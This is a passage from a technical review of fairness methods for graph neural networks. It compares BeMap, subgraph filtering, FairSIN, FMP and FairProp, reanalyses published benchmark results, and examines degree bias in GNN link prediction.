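| | Pokec-z accuracy | Pokec-z ΔSP | Pokec-z ΔEO | NBA accuracy | NBA ΔSP | NBA ΔEO |
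|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, all links | 70.6 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 72.2 | 4.0 | 13.1 |
| Uniform sampling | 69.7 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 72.7 | 3.7 | 12.0 |
| Degree-based sampling | 70.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 71.6 | 4.3 | 14.9 |
| Balance scores | 68.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 65.4 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

On Pokec-z, uniform sampling alone achieved about half of the reduction in ΔSP. Lin and colleagues leave unclear whether the two alternatives also kept equal numbers of contacts from each group. If they did, the table compares only ways of picking contacts within a balanced sample, and all three sampled results show the effect of balancing. If they did not, dropping links at random was enough to produce that reduction.

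The earlier factor for group separation, |2h − 1|√n, predicts an effect of the second kind. Random dropping reduces the number of records n but leaves the own-group share h unchanged, so everybody's average is noisier and the groups become harder to tell apart. The noise also makes the labels harder to tell apart, which fits the lower accuracy of all three sampling methods on Pokec-z.

The trade-off between fairness and accuracy in balancing is clearest in the NBA results. Using balance scores lowered ΔEO by nine points, a reduction that uniform sampling did not match, but it also lowered accuracy by seven points. ΔSP hardly changed under any of the methods. The network is small, so seven points correspond to only five or six players in the test set.

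### Weakening selected links

A balanced sample discards many links that may be harmless. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks*, try to find the links that spread group information most and weaken only those. Their method has three parts:

1. Mark a link if its two ends belong to the same group and at least one other condition holds. Either one end is a hub, meaning that its degree is above a chosen quantile, or the two ends have a contact in common, so that the link is part of a triangle.
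2. In each averaging step, drop every marked link with probability p, and otherwise multiply its message by a factor γ below 1. All other links keep their full weight.
3. During training, add a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. The penalty grows from zero over the first 100 passes.

The reasoning behind the first part is that a hub's record enters many people's averages, and that in a triangle the same information reaches a person by several paths. But the selection is broad. Lu and colleagues tried quantiles of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so a "hub" is anyone in roughly the better-connected half of the network. At the median setting, hubs have at least half of all link ends, so if links form regardless of degree, at least three quarters of them involve a hub, before counting triangles. In a network as segregated as Pokec-n, the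 filter therefore marks most links.

It also weakens the marked links only moderately. With p = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, the middle of the range they tried, a marked link keeps 64 percent of its weight on average. If the filter marked all eight links to the person's own group in the segregated example, the own-group share would fall from 0.90 to 0.86, and the distance between the group averages would shrink by about a tenth.

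Lu and colleagues tested the method on five networks, with ten runs each, and also tested versions with individual parts removed or replaced. The table gives ΔSP in percentage points.

| | NBA | German | Credit | Income | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 9.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| Filter without penalty | 6.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 21.8 | 0.6 |
| Penalty without filter | 9.2 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
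| Filter and penalty (full method) | 2.3 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Penalty and same number of random links filtered | 7.4 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

The full method had a smaller gap than the GCN on every network and was 5 to 11 points more accurate. Lu and colleagues attribute the gains to targeted filtering and to how they train the model, but their own comparisons do not support the claim about targeted filtering. On German, Credit and Income, the penalty alone produced a smaller gap than the full method. Filtering random links produced a smaller gap than filtering the selected ones on four of the five networks, although the difference on Pokec-n is only 0.05 points. Without the penalty, the filter left a gap of almost 22 points on Income. Random filtering probably does as well because, when the filter marks most links, a random selection of the same size contains mostly the same links.

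NBA is the exception, where the full method's gap of 2.3 points is far below the others. However, this gap varied by 2.2 points between runs, and ten other settings of the method gave gaps of 4.8 to 9.3 points on the same network, so the figure is probably a favourable one out of many. The filter raised accuracy slightly, by up to 1.3 points over the penalty alone, but random filtering was nearly as accurate.

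The method also provides little evidence about averaging because its filter can affect predictions only through the weights learned in training. Lu and colleagues note that the model does not need the sensitive attribute when it makes predictions. The marks depend on that attribute, so predictions must use the full network.

### Adding information about the other group

FairSIN, the method by Yang and colleagues whose margin theorem appeared earlier, keeps all the links. It adds to each person's features an estimate of what their contacts in the other group look like:

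1. For everyone who has contacts in the other group, average those contacts' features.
2. Train a small neural network to predict this average from the person's own features, so that people without such contacts also get an estimate.
3. Add the estimate, multiplied by a weight δ, to the person's features, and then run message passing as usual.

In the two-group example, the average record is 0 in group A and 0.4 in group B. With perfect estimates, members of A gain 0.4δ and members of B gain nothing. The distance between the groups falls to 0.4(1 − δ) and disappears at δ = 1. Everyone still averages over ten records, so the method avoids the extra noise of balanced sampling.

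The second step is the weak point because the estimate depends only on the person's own features, so it can differ between the groups only as far as those features reveal group membership. If the risk score were the only feature, the best estimate would on average be 0.015 higher for A than for B, instead of 0.4, and adding the estimate would change almost nothing. With dozens of features that together identify the group, the estimate can be much better. Feature-based correction is therefore weakest where the features contain little information about group membership and the links contain most of it, which is also where message passing adds the most bias.

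Lu and colleagues tested FairSIN on their five networks. It reduced a GCN's parity gap from 3.5 to 0.8 points on Credit and from 14.7 to 6.6 on Income, but left the gap the same or slightly larger on NBA, German and Pokec-n. The Credit result may be misleading, because Ye and colleagues found that FairSIN gave nearly everyone in that dataset a positive prediction.

### Fairness inside the smoothing step

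Averaging over neighbours can also be written as the solution to an optimisation problem. For APPNP, the personalised PageRank model, that problem is to find representations that stay close to the output of an ordinary neural network and differ little between linked people. Each round of averaging is one step towards the solution:

H ← (1 − γ)SH + γH⁰,

where H⁰ is the network's output, S is the connection matrix with square-root weights and γ sets how much of the original output each round mixes back in. Three methods add a fairness condition to this problem, so that every round of averaging also reduces the difference between groups.

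**FMP.** Jiang and colleagues add a penalty of λ_f times the difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities, summed over the classes. Each round has five steps:

1. Average over the neighbours with the formula above.
2. Subtract the current correction and compute everyone's predicted probabilities.
3. Measure the difference between the groups' average probabilities and add it, multiplied by 1/(2γ), to a running total u for each class.
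4. Cap each total at λ_f in either direction.
5. Recalculate the correction with the new totals and subtract it from the result of step 1.

With two classes, the correction to a person's score for class 1 is

γ · p(1 − p) · (u₁ − u₀) / N,

with opposite signs for the two groups. Here p is the person's predicted probability and N the size of their group. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone at 0.5 and about 0.05 for someone at 0.95, so the method moves undecided cases about five times as much as confident ones. Members of the smaller group move further than members of the larger one.

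| | Pokec-z accuracy | Pokec-z ΔSP | Pokec-n accuracy | Pokec-n ΔSP | NBA accuracy | NBA ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 70.5 | 1.6 | 72.5 | 1.5 | 65.6 | 22.4 |
| GCN | 71.8 | 3.3 | 73.1 | 3.5 | 61.9 | 23.7 |
| FMP | 70.5 | 0.8 | 72.2 | 0.7 | 73.3 | 18.9 |

FMP had the smallest parity gap on all three networks. Jiang and colleagues report that its gap on Pokec-z was 50 percent below the lowest among the other models, but they again leave out JKNet. They also write that FMP had the lowest ΔEO on every network, although their table shows JKNet lower on Pokec-n and GAT slightly lower on NBA. On both Pokec networks, FMP was about as accurate as the MLP, so it lost whatever accuracy the GCN had gained from the links.

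The published formulas also make it doubtful that the correction produced the result on the Pokec networks. The running totals can grow by at most 1/(2γ) per round, and the correction divides them by the size of the group, which is about 24,000 for the smaller region in Pokec-z. Even with the largest possible gap between the groups, ten rounds would change the difference between a user's two scores by only about 0.001. That could reverse a prediction only if the user's probability were within 0.03 percentage points of one half. If the code follows the formulas, most of the improvement must have another cause, such as how strongly the tuned model smooths over the network. In NBA, where the smaller group has about 107 players, the same calculation allows a change of about 0.26, which is large enough to matter.

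A later test by Kariotakis and Konar fits this. Their models predicted a number for each user instead of a class. On Pokec-z, the difference between the regions' average predictions was 0.096 for FMP and 0.091 for plain APPNP. On Pokec-n, it was 0.154 for FMP and 0.152 for APPNP.

**GMMD**, as Lin and colleagues describe it, adds a different penalty to the smoothing problem, the maximum mean discrepancy. This is the average similarity between members of group 0, plus the average similarity between members of group 1, minus twice the average similarity across the groups. Reducing it moves each person's representation towards similar people in the other group and away from similar people in their own. With a suitable measure of similarity, the penalty compares the groups' whole distributions, so it would detect the earlier case of two groups with equal averages but different spreads.

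**FairProp.** In October 2026, Kariotakis and Konar replaced the penalty with a hard condition that the groups' average representations must be equal. The method adds one operation to each round of APPNP. After averaging over the neighbours, every member v of group k moves by the difference between the overall average and their group's average:

h*ᵥ = hᵥ + h̄ − h̄ₖ.

This is the smallest total change that makes the group averages equal. It has no parameters and takes less computation than the averaging step. A looser version allows the averages to differ by up to a chosen tolerance and changes only the features whose averages differ by more.

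In the segregated example with groups of equal size, one round of averaging followed by this shift gives both groups an average error of 0.2 and leaves the spread at 0.32. The lender then wrongly refuses 17.1 percent of each group. Balanced sampling also closes the gap, but the lender wrongly refuses 33.6 percent of each group because the denoising is lost.

Kariotakis and Konar trained each model 20 times on four networks. Accuracy is in percent and ΔSP in percentage points.

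| | Credit | Recidivism | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP: accuracy | 80.9 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| APPNP: ΔSP | 3.5 | 18.4 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| FairProp: accuracy | 80.8 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 67.3 |
| FairProp: ΔSP | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The parity gap shrank by a factor of 5 to 33, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points. This supports one link in the theory by showing that differences between the groups' average representations account for most of the gap in these models. On Recidivism, about a fifth of the gap remained after the averages were equal, so it must come from differences in how the representations vary within each group. Accuracy on Recidivism is about 20 points below what other laboratories report for a GCN on the same data, so the test gives little evidence of how much accuracy a good model would lose with this method.

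FairProp cannot show where the difference came from, because its shift removes the difference whether it arose in the averaging or was already in H⁰, the output of a network that does not use the links.

Kariotakis and Konar argue for shifting in every round instead of once at the end. A single shift moves the smaller group much further than the larger one; with a 90–10 split and averages 0.4 apart, the minority moves by 0.36 and the majority by 0.04. Repeated shifts spread the correction through the network and give the smoothest representations that satisfy the condition, but each one is divided between the groups in the same proportion as a single shift. If everyone has the same number of contacts and all members of a group have the same share of own-group contacts, the two versions give exactly the same result. The advantage of repeated shifts therefore depends on how much neighbourhoods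 differ within a group.

Making the averages equal also adds more error when the groups really differ in what the model should predict. In the example, the difference of 0.4 was an error. If it were real, the shift would make members of B look safer than they are and members of A riskier. When the task was to predict a number, FairProp removed the difference between the group averages completely on all three networks. The average error stayed at about 0.2 on the Pokec networks but rose from 0.404 to 0.481 on German credit data, where the version with a tolerance undid part of that increase.

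### Accuracy costs and errors by group

Three of the methods have results on the Pokec networks, so a rough comparison is possible. Each entry gives the comparison model's figure first and the fair method's second.

| | Pokec-z accuracy | Pokec-z ΔSP | Pokec-n accuracy | Pokec-n ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeMap against GCN | 70.6 → 68.9 | 8.9 → 0.7 | 68.4 → 68.4 | 6.8 → 5.6 |
| FMP against GCN | 71.8 → 70.5 | 3.3 → 0.8 | 73.1 → 72.2 | 3.5 → 0.7 |
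| FairProp against APPNP | 67.6 → 67.2 | 5.2 → 0.7 | 67.7 → 67.3 | 6.6 → 0.2 |

Within each pair, FairProp lost the least accuracy relative to its reduction on Pokec-z, as the example suggests, because it keeps every neighbour. Comparisons across rows are less reliable because the laboratories started from different baselines. Subgraph Filtering has no Pokec-n result because Lu and colleagues grouped the fields of work differently. Their GCN reached 85 percent accuracy on that dataset, so their task was easier.

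The methods also differ in how they use group membership. FMP and FairProp use everyone's group membership each time they make a prediction, which may be unlawful or impossible for a lender. BeMap uses it to sample neighbours.

The main results for these methods don't include error rates by group. Lin et al., Jiang et al. and Lu et al. report overall accuracy, ΔSP and ΔEO. For classification, Kariotakis and Konar report accuracy and ΔSP and leave equal opportunity to future work.

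On Pokec-z, BeMap may have reduced the error gap between regions slightly or substantially, depending on whether ΔSP and ΔEO favour the same region. If they do, and half of each group has a positive label as assumed earlier, the gap was 1.1 points for the GCN and 0.8 for BeMap. Balancing would then have removed nearly all of the predictions' dependence on region but hardly any of the difference in errors. If the two measures favour opposite regions, the error gap under the same assumption is their sum, which fell from 16.7 points to 2.3.

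## Benchmarks, reruns and the quality of the test data

Most results for fairness methods come from their own inventors, who test them on some of the same six networks. Qian and colleagues trained and tuned four models on all six: an MLP, a GCN and two fairness methods built on a GCN. The first, FairGNN, trains against a second model that is trained to predict the sensitive attribute. The other, NIFTY, from Agarwal and colleagues, trains a GNN to give a person the same representation when the sensitive attribute changes. The table gives accuracy in percent followed by ΔSP in points, averaged over five runs.

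| | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 71.4 / 7.3 | 71.5 / 36.7 | 69.8 / 1.8 | 70.4 / 4.8 |
| Bail | 88.1 / 0.8 | 84.5 / 7.4 | 84.5 / 7.3 | 77.7 / 5.0 |
| Credit | 76.9 / 2.3 | 73.6 / 11.5 | 73.4 / 4.4 | 73.5 / 8.6 |
| Pokec-z | 65.2 / 2.8 | 69.4 / 4.8 | 66.0 / 2.4 | 64.5 / 3.5 |
| Pokec-n | 67.4 / 6.6 | 70.2 / 7.8 | 65.7 / 5.8 | 65.6 / 5.7 |
| NBA | 67.3 / 4.0 | 72.0 / 2.0 | 70.3 / 1.9 | 62.4 / 6.2 |

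On German, Bail and Credit, the GCN is no more accurate than the MLP, and its parity gap (ΔSP) is five to ten times the MLP's. On the Pokec and NBA networks, the links raise accuracy by about 3 to 5 points and change ΔSP by 2 points or less. Qian and colleagues conclude that none of the six networks has informative links, but their figures support this only for German, Bail and Credit.

NIFTY also did worse in the rerun than in its original tests. Agarwal and colleagues reported that it made five GNNs 92 percent fairer on average, by a counterfactual measure, without making their predictions worse. In the rerun on Bail, the GCN ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 88.8 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent for NIFTY.

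### Links that repeat the features

The links in German join clients with similar account activity. Those in Bail join defendants with similar criminal records and demographics, and those in Credit join customers with similar spending and payments. The models already have this data as features, so the links add little new information.

Qian and colleagues counted the links by the group and label of the people at each end, so label homophily can be compared with chance. In German, 59 percent of links join people with the same label, and random links would give 58 percent. In Credit the shares are 74 and 66 percent. The gap is wider in Bail, at 78 against 53 percent, so its links do carry information about the label. But the records alone already give 88 percent accuracy, and averaging mixes in contacts, more than a fifth of whom have the other label.

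Qian and colleagues also object to researchers merging many categories into two. The Pokec label, for instance, reduces all fields of work to a yes-or-no question.

### Rebuilt and new networks

To make the links useful, Qian and colleagues added and deleted some of them according to the true labels:

- In German, they deleted 4,000 links between men with different labels and added 2,500 between people of the same gender and label.
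- In Bail, they deleted 40,000 links between defendants of different races with the same label and added 39,000 between defendants who share both.
- In Credit, they deleted 300,000 links between members of the larger age group with different labels. (Their text says 30,000, but their link counts differ by 300,000.)

They also collected two new networks from Twitter, in which a link means one account follows another. Sport contains 3,508 basketball and baseball players, with race as the sensitive attribute and the sport as the label. Occupation contains 6,951 people in psychology or computer science, with gender as the sensitive attribute and the field as the label. The features summarise each person's tweets. In both networks, 95 percent of links join people with the same label.

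The last column of the next table follows from the group sizes. It gives the ΔSP of a model that makes no mistakes.

| | MLP | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY | Perfect model's ΔSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New German | 71.4 / 7.3 | 82.1 / 24.5 | 77.5 / 18.9 | 74.4 / 4.3 | 7.5 |
| New Bail | 88.1 / 0.8 | 92.2 / 10.0 | 91.6 / 9.3 | 80.5 / 5.4 | 7.5 |
| New Credit | 76.9 / 2.3 | 82.6 / 16.9 | 79.0 / 6.8 | 75.7 / 6.9 | 5.6 |
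| Sport | 66.9 / 30.4 | 95.2 / 81.1 | 94.5 / 78.5 | 89.0 / 70.2 | 85.5 |
| Occupation | 78.6 / 21.4 | 81.7 / 25.2 | 80.9 / 22.8 | 78.1 / 20.9 | 33.5 |

The GCN is now more accurate than the MLP everywhere. On the three rebuilt networks, this is partly because the rebuilding put information about the labels into the links. No lender could build such a network, since it would have to know in advance who will repay. The changes to Credit also removed misleading links from only one age group, and the GCN's ΔEO on Credit rose from 9.6 to 24.3 points. These networks are useful for testing whether a method copes with biased links, but not for measuring how much bias real links cause.

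The large gaps on Sport have little to do with message passing. In this sample, 92 percent of white players and 7 percent of Black players play baseball, so any accurate model has a ΔSP near 85 points. Qian and colleagues count the rise in ΔSP from 30.4 for the MLP to 81.1 for the GCN as a loss of fairness, but the GCN's ΔEO was only 3.5 points, compared with 9.0 for the MLP. On Occupation, too, the GCN's ΔSP is larger than the MLP's and closer to a perfect model's.

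No method did best in every comparison. FairGNN kept most of the GCN's accuracy on New Bail and Sport but hardly reduced ΔSP on either. NIFTY reduced ΔSP on all three rebuilt networks but was less accurate than the MLP on two of them.

### Which version of a model to report

A network changes with every pass over the training data, so researchers have to choose one version to test. For ordinary models, they usually choose the one that does best on separate validation data. For fair methods, they must also decide how much accuracy to give up, and Qian and colleagues found that papers do this differently. The FairGNN code discards versions that score below preset thresholds and picks the fairest of the rest. Agarwal and colleagues chose the NIFTY version with the lowest validation loss but, in the same paper, chose the FairGNN version with the best ranking score.

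The rule used to select a version of a model can decide the result. When Qian and colleagues selected FairGNN on NBA by its ranking score, they got a ΔSP and ΔEO of zero and an accuracy of 47.9 percent. That version ranked the players better than any other version they compared, but it put every score below the cutoff, so it predicted a low salary for everyone. The same paper compares selection rules for NIFTY on German twice. In the main text, choosing by validation loss gives a ΔSP of 8.2 points and choosing by preset scores gives 2.6. In the appendix, the figures are 1.1 and 1.7, which reverses the order.

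Qian and colleagues propose one rule for selecting a version of each model. The rule keeps the versions that reach at least 95 percent of the best validation accuracy, ranking score and F1, and selects the one with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO. It then repeats the selection with the threshold lowered one point at a time to 90 percent. As printed, the procedure never stops early, so it always returns the version with the smallest sum among those that reach 90 percent. The rule also applies to the MLP and the GCN, so their gaps probably look smaller than in papers that select plain models by accuracy alone.

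### A benchmark on knowledge graphs

Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, used networks of people from three public databases, YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata. Links join people with a relationship such as parent and child or siblings. The smallest network has about 128,000 people and the largest 1.1 million. For YAGO and DBpedia, the model predicts whether someone works in politics or education rather than in the arts, and the groups are Western and non-Western nationalities. For Wikidata, it predicts whether someone is a politician, and the groups are men and women.

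Sasaki combined eight methods (including an unmodified GNN), four types of GNN, and three rules for choosing the version to test, which gives 96 combinations. The version chosen was the one with the highest accuracy, the highest F1, or the highest value of accuracy plus F1 minus half the sum of ΔSP and ΔEO. Sasaki tried each combination on the three new networks and six existing ones, with five data splits per network. Some combinations ran out of memory or time. BIND, which deletes harmful training nodes, finished within 24 hours only on the two smallest networks.

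The next table shows the percentage of the variation in the results attributed to each of the three choices. It uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a total among several contributors.

| | Fairness method | Backbone | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity networks (Bail, Credit): ΔSP | 55.1 | 6.5 | 38.4 |
| Similarity networks: ΔEO | 12.3 | 39.2 | 48.5 |
| Pokec networks: ΔSP | 84.4 | 0.9 | 14.7 |
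| Pokec networks: ΔEO | 69.1 | 1.1 | 29.7 |
| Knowledge graphs: ΔSP | 48.5 | 4.0 | 47.4 |
| Knowledge graphs: ΔEO | 48.3 | 2.3 | 49.5 |

On the knowledge graphs, the selection rule affected fairness about as much as the method did, so when a paper changes both at once, readers can't tell which one reduced the gap. The shares in each row add up to 100, so they show the relative weight of the three choices but not how much the results vary by chance.

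Some methods did worse than in their original papers. With a GCN selected by accuracy, BIND raised ΔSP on a small version of Pokec-z from 7.1 to 11.0 points, whereas in the original paper ΔSP fell from 7.3 to 1.0. FairGB, the rebalancing method, raised ΔSP on Bail from 8.3 to 10.3 points and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. In the original paper, ΔSP fell from 3.8 to 0.8 and accuracy rose, but those experiments used GraphSAGE, so the backbone may explain part of the difference. Simple undersampling, which makes the training groups equal by leaving people out, had the smallest ΔSP on both small Pokec networks.

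Sasaki also found that more accurate models had larger parity gaps (ΔSP) on the knowledge graphs. The correlation between ranking score and ΔSP was 0.87 on Wikidata, compared with 0.22 and 0.38 on the small Pokec networks. Much of this follows from the labels. Among the Wikidata people with known labels, 77 percent of the men and 21 percent of the women are politicians, so a perfect model would have a ΔSP of 56 points.

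Two of the published tables probably have swapped column headings. The first lists a sensitive homophily of about 0.5 and a label homophily of 0.95 for the full Pokec networks, the reverse of what other laboratories found. If these columns are swapped for every dataset, YAGO and DBpedia are as segregated by nationality as Pokec is by region, at 97 percent. In the main results table, the headings for the F1 and ranking scores also seem to be swapped.

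Sasaki lists the restriction to two labels and two groups as a limitation, along with the use of ΔSP and ΔEO as the only group measures. With only two groups, a gap between two non-Western nationalities would not appear in any of these figures. The benchmark also has no MLP, so it can't separate the effect of the links from that of the features.

### Smaller gaps through false positives

Lowering the cutoff is enough to shrink ΔSP and ΔEO, because it brings a model closer to approving everyone. Suppose 85 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B would repay a loan. In group A, repayers score 1 on average and defaulters score 0. Everyone in group B scores 0.4 lower than they would in group A, perhaps because message passing has propagated an error. All scores have a spread of 1. The lender changes only the cutoff.

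| | Cutoff 0 | Cutoff −1 | Cutoff −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.7% | 79.9% | 77.6% |
| ΔSP | 17.9 points | 7.7 points | 0.1 points |
| ΔEO | 11.6 points | 3.2 points | 0.0 points |
| Defaulters approved | 40% | 76% | 99.6% |
| Error rate, group A | 21.0% | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| Error rate, group B | 29.5% | 25.6% | 29.9% |
| Error gap | 8.5 points | 11.1 points | 14.9 points |

The last column is better than the first on accuracy, ΔSP and ΔEO. But in the last column the lender approves almost every defaulter, and the error gap is 14.9 points, up from 8.5. Approving defaulters hardly lowers accuracy because most people repay.

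Ye and colleagues found this pattern in published methods on Credit. The plain GCN gave a positive prediction to 46 percent of the people whose true label was negative. Five of the seven fairness methods they tested had a ΔSP below 5 points, but those five had false positive rates of 71 to 99.8 percent. The pattern was much weaker on the Pokec networks, where about half the labels are positive.

FairSIN had the highest approval rate, so its predictions were close to those of a model that approves everyone. On Credit, such a model misclassifies 21.6 percent of the larger age group and 27.2 percent of the smaller one, an error gap of 5.6 points. The GCN's published averages imply a gap of roughly 7 points if the GCN favours the larger group and close to zero if it favours the smaller one. So FairSIN either narrowed the gap only slightly or widened it.

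Sasaki's tables show that even a plain GNN can end up in this position. If the test set has the same share of positive labels as the whole Credit network, the averages imply false positive rates of 87 to 99 percent for every method that finished, including 92 percent for the plain GCN. On Wikidata, FairGNN had the smallest ΔSP, 0.2 points, but its accuracy was 66.5 percent, and labelling everyone a politician would give about 67 percent. FairSIN raised accuracy to 73.0 percent and ΔSP to 21.1 points. Sasaki counts this as a fair method making predictions less fair. More likely, FairSIN had learned to tell some politicians from other people and the plain GCN had not.

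Ye and colleagues' own method, FairGSE, changes the weights of the links so that information mixes more between groups. On Credit it had a false positive rate of 41.5 percent and a ΔSP of 5.1 points, a better combination than any of its competitors achieved. The theorem behind it is less convincing. It says that for any classifier

false positive rate ≤ r/(1 + r) + √(2ΔH),

where r is the share of negative labels and ΔH measures how far the network is from a perfectly even one. On Credit, r/(1 + r) is 0.18. A classifier that says yes to everyone has a false positive rate of 1 on every network, including one with ΔH = 0, so the bound can't be true in general. The proof assumes that the average false positive rate is at most r/(1 + r) and does not derive it.

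### The same method on the same network

FMP, which builds a fairness penalty into message passing, has the smallest parity gap on the NBA dataset in the paper that introduced FMP, but the largest in a paper on a competing method.

| NBA | Accuracy, GCN | ΔSP, GCN | Accuracy, FMP | ΔSP, FMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues (FMP's inventors) | 61.9 | 23.7 | 73.3 | 18.9 |
| Lin and colleagues (BeMap's inventors) | 72.2 | 4.0 | 67.6 | 31.4 |
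| Qian and colleagues | 72.0 | 2.0 | – | – |

Tuning probably explains part of the difference for FMP. Lin and colleagues ran competing methods with the default settings in each method's published code. With those settings, FMP was right about only 57 percent of the defendants in Bail, which is worse than always predicting the more common label. The defaults may also have been a poor fit for NBA.

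Tuning FMP can't explain why the plain GCN's gap was 23.7 points in one laboratory and 4.0 in another. The choice of test players matters because only about 27 of them belong to the smaller nationality group. If each run used a new random test set, ΔSP would vary by about ten points between runs through chance alone. Jiang and Lin report standard deviations of between 1 and 3 points for these models, which suggests that their five runs shared one test set and differed only in the random starting weights. If so, the published margins leave out the largest source of random variation, and two laboratories with different test players could easily disagree by 20 points. Sasaki's benchmark did use a new split for each run.

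The random choice of test users makes a much smaller difference on the full Pokec-z network, about one point, so the spread in published gaps for a GCN, from 2.3 to 9.9 points, must have other causes. One cause is that the same dataset name can refer to different data. Pokec-z has 5,631 users in Lin and colleagues' paper, 7,659 in Sasaki's small version and 67,797 in most others. Sasaki's GCN was 69 percent accurate on the small version and 90 percent on the full one, where about 6,700 users have labels and a smaller share of these are positive. The Credit dataset has about 95 links per customer in the work of Qian and Ye, but about nine in Sasaki's.

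### Accuracy for each group

On data about real people, these benchmarks can show that predictions depend on region, age or gender, but not which group the model is wrong about more often, because they don't report accuracy by group. Ye and colleagues come closest by reporting false positive rates, but only for all groups combined.

Qian and colleagues report accuracy for each type of node, meaning each combination of group and label, in two synthetic networks of 5,000 nodes. They assigned each node a label and a group, set the probability of a link between each pair of types, and then drew features that depend partly on the label and partly on the group. Weighting the published accuracies by the number of nodes of each type gives the error rates in this table.

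| | Syn-1, MLP | Syn-1, GCN | Syn-2, MLP | Syn-2, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΔSP | 1.8 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 22.0 |
| ΔEO | 4.4 | 10.4 | 7.6 | 24.1 |
| Error rate, group 0 | 19% | 11% | 28% | 16% |
| Error rate, group 1 | 24% | 14% | 30% | 26% |
| Error gap | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points | 10 points |

Message passing increased ΔSP by about 10 points in both networks, but the error gap between groups shrank in Syn-1 and grew in Syn-2. Message passing reduced every group's error rate, but in Syn-2 it reduced group 0's much more than group 1's, which widened the gap.

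In Syn-1, links are densest among group 0's negative cases and group 1's positive cases. The GCN's accuracy rose from 82 to 95 percent on group 0's negatives and from 76 to 92 percent on group 1's positives, and changed little for everyone else. Its remaining mistakes are therefore mostly missed positives in group 0 and false positives in group 1, which raises ΔSP even though both groups have a similar number of mistakes.

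In Syn-2, accuracy on positive cases rose by about 15 points for group 0 and fell by about one point for group 1. FairGNN reduced ΔSP to 1.8 points in Syn-1 and 1.2 in Syn-2, but the accuracies by group cover only the MLP and the GCN, so it is unknown whether FairGNN also made the errors more equal.

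## Recommendation, link prediction and systems in use

Social networks and scholarly search tools use GNNs to suggest friends, collaborators and papers. The model does this by link prediction, giving each pair of nodes a score, and the platform shows people the highest-scoring pairs. People act on these suggestions, which changes the network that the next model learns from.

### A bonus for the well connected

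A common link score is the dot product of the two nodes' final representations. Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2023) argue in *Networked Inequality* that with Kipf and Welling's square-root weights, this score favours people who already have many links. Under this normalisation, the weight of u's influence on v is a random-walk probability multiplied by √(nᵥ/nᵤ). The factor √nᵥ is the same for every u, so it multiplies v's whole representation, and the score for i and j therefore contains the factor √(nᵢnⱼ).

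The rest of the score compares what the two nodes have gathered from their surroundings. If the members of a group link almost only to each other, and a random walk soon forgets where it started, everyone in the group gathers the same mixture. Then only the degree factor distinguishes one pair from another:

score(i, j) ≈ C · √(nᵢnⱼ), with the same C for every pair in the group.

In a group where some members have 24 contacts (n = 25) and others have three (n = 4), the model gives two well-connected members a score of 25C, a mixed pair 10C and two poorly connected members 4C. It therefore ranks a well-connected stranger above a poorly connected one for every member of the group.

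The theorem's weak assumption is that the random walk is long enough for its endpoint not to depend on where it started. Most GCNs have two layers, so the walk takes only two steps. In a group of 1,000 people with ten contacts each, two steps reach at most 101 people, and the theorem's error bound is thousands of times larger than the score it predicts. The degree factor does not need this assumption, which is probably why the formula is more accurate than the theorem guarantees.

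Subramonian, Sagun and Sun tested the formula on ten citation, collaboration and online social networks, including Cora and a network of Last.fm users grouped by home country. They trained each model ten times. The formula predicted the GCN's scores well on all but one network. The test is somewhat generous, since they estimated each group's constant from the same scores that the formula then predicted. The fit was also worse for pairs with few links, where the model relied more on feature similarity.

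Plain averaging has no factor √nᵥ, so the same theory predicts an equal score for every pair within a group. That prediction failed.

### A fairness measure within groups

Earlier work on fair link prediction mostly compared links within groups to links between groups. Subramonian and colleagues instead look inside one group, such as computer scientists, and split it by a second attribute, such as gender. Their measure, Δ, is the difference in average score between pairs that include a man and pairs that include a woman. The other member of each pair can be anyone in the field.

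By the formula, Δ is proportional to the difference between men's and women's average √n. In the paper's example, men in computer science average three links within the field and women average 1.25. If everyone had the average number of links for their gender, men would score 1.55 times as high as women.

To reduce the gap, they add λ times the average Δ over all groups to the training loss. The next table compares models trained without this penalty and with the strongest one they tried (λ = 4). Gaps are in percentage points of predicted probability. The ranking score is the percent chance that the model ranks a random real link above a random non-link.

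| | Gap, no penalty | Gap, λ = 4 | Ranking score, no penalty | Ranking score, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBA, square-root weights | 1.3 | 0.0 | 75.2 | 75.3 |
| NBA, plain average | 2.3 | 0.0 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| Citations (DBLP), square-root weights | 14.5 | 7.2 | 77.8 | 74.1 |
| Citations (DBLP), plain average | 22.1 | 10.0 | 77.6 | 76.2 |
| German, square-root weights | 4.5 | 1.2 | 91.2 | 87.6 |
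| German, plain average | 8.7 | 3.7 | 91.3 | 87.1 |

The penalty cut every gap by at least half. It did not lower the ranking score on NBA, where the gap was already tiny, but lowered it by up to four points on the other two networks. In theory, plain averaging should have no gap. Without the penalty, however, its gap was larger than the other normalisation's on all three networks, so changing the normalisation does not solve the problem.

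Like ΔSP, Δ can be positive even for a perfect predictor, for instance if men in a field actually form more new links. Errors may even follow the opposite pattern. Subramonian and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Wang and Derr that GNNs often predict links better for nodes with few links, the reverse of the degree bias common in node classification.

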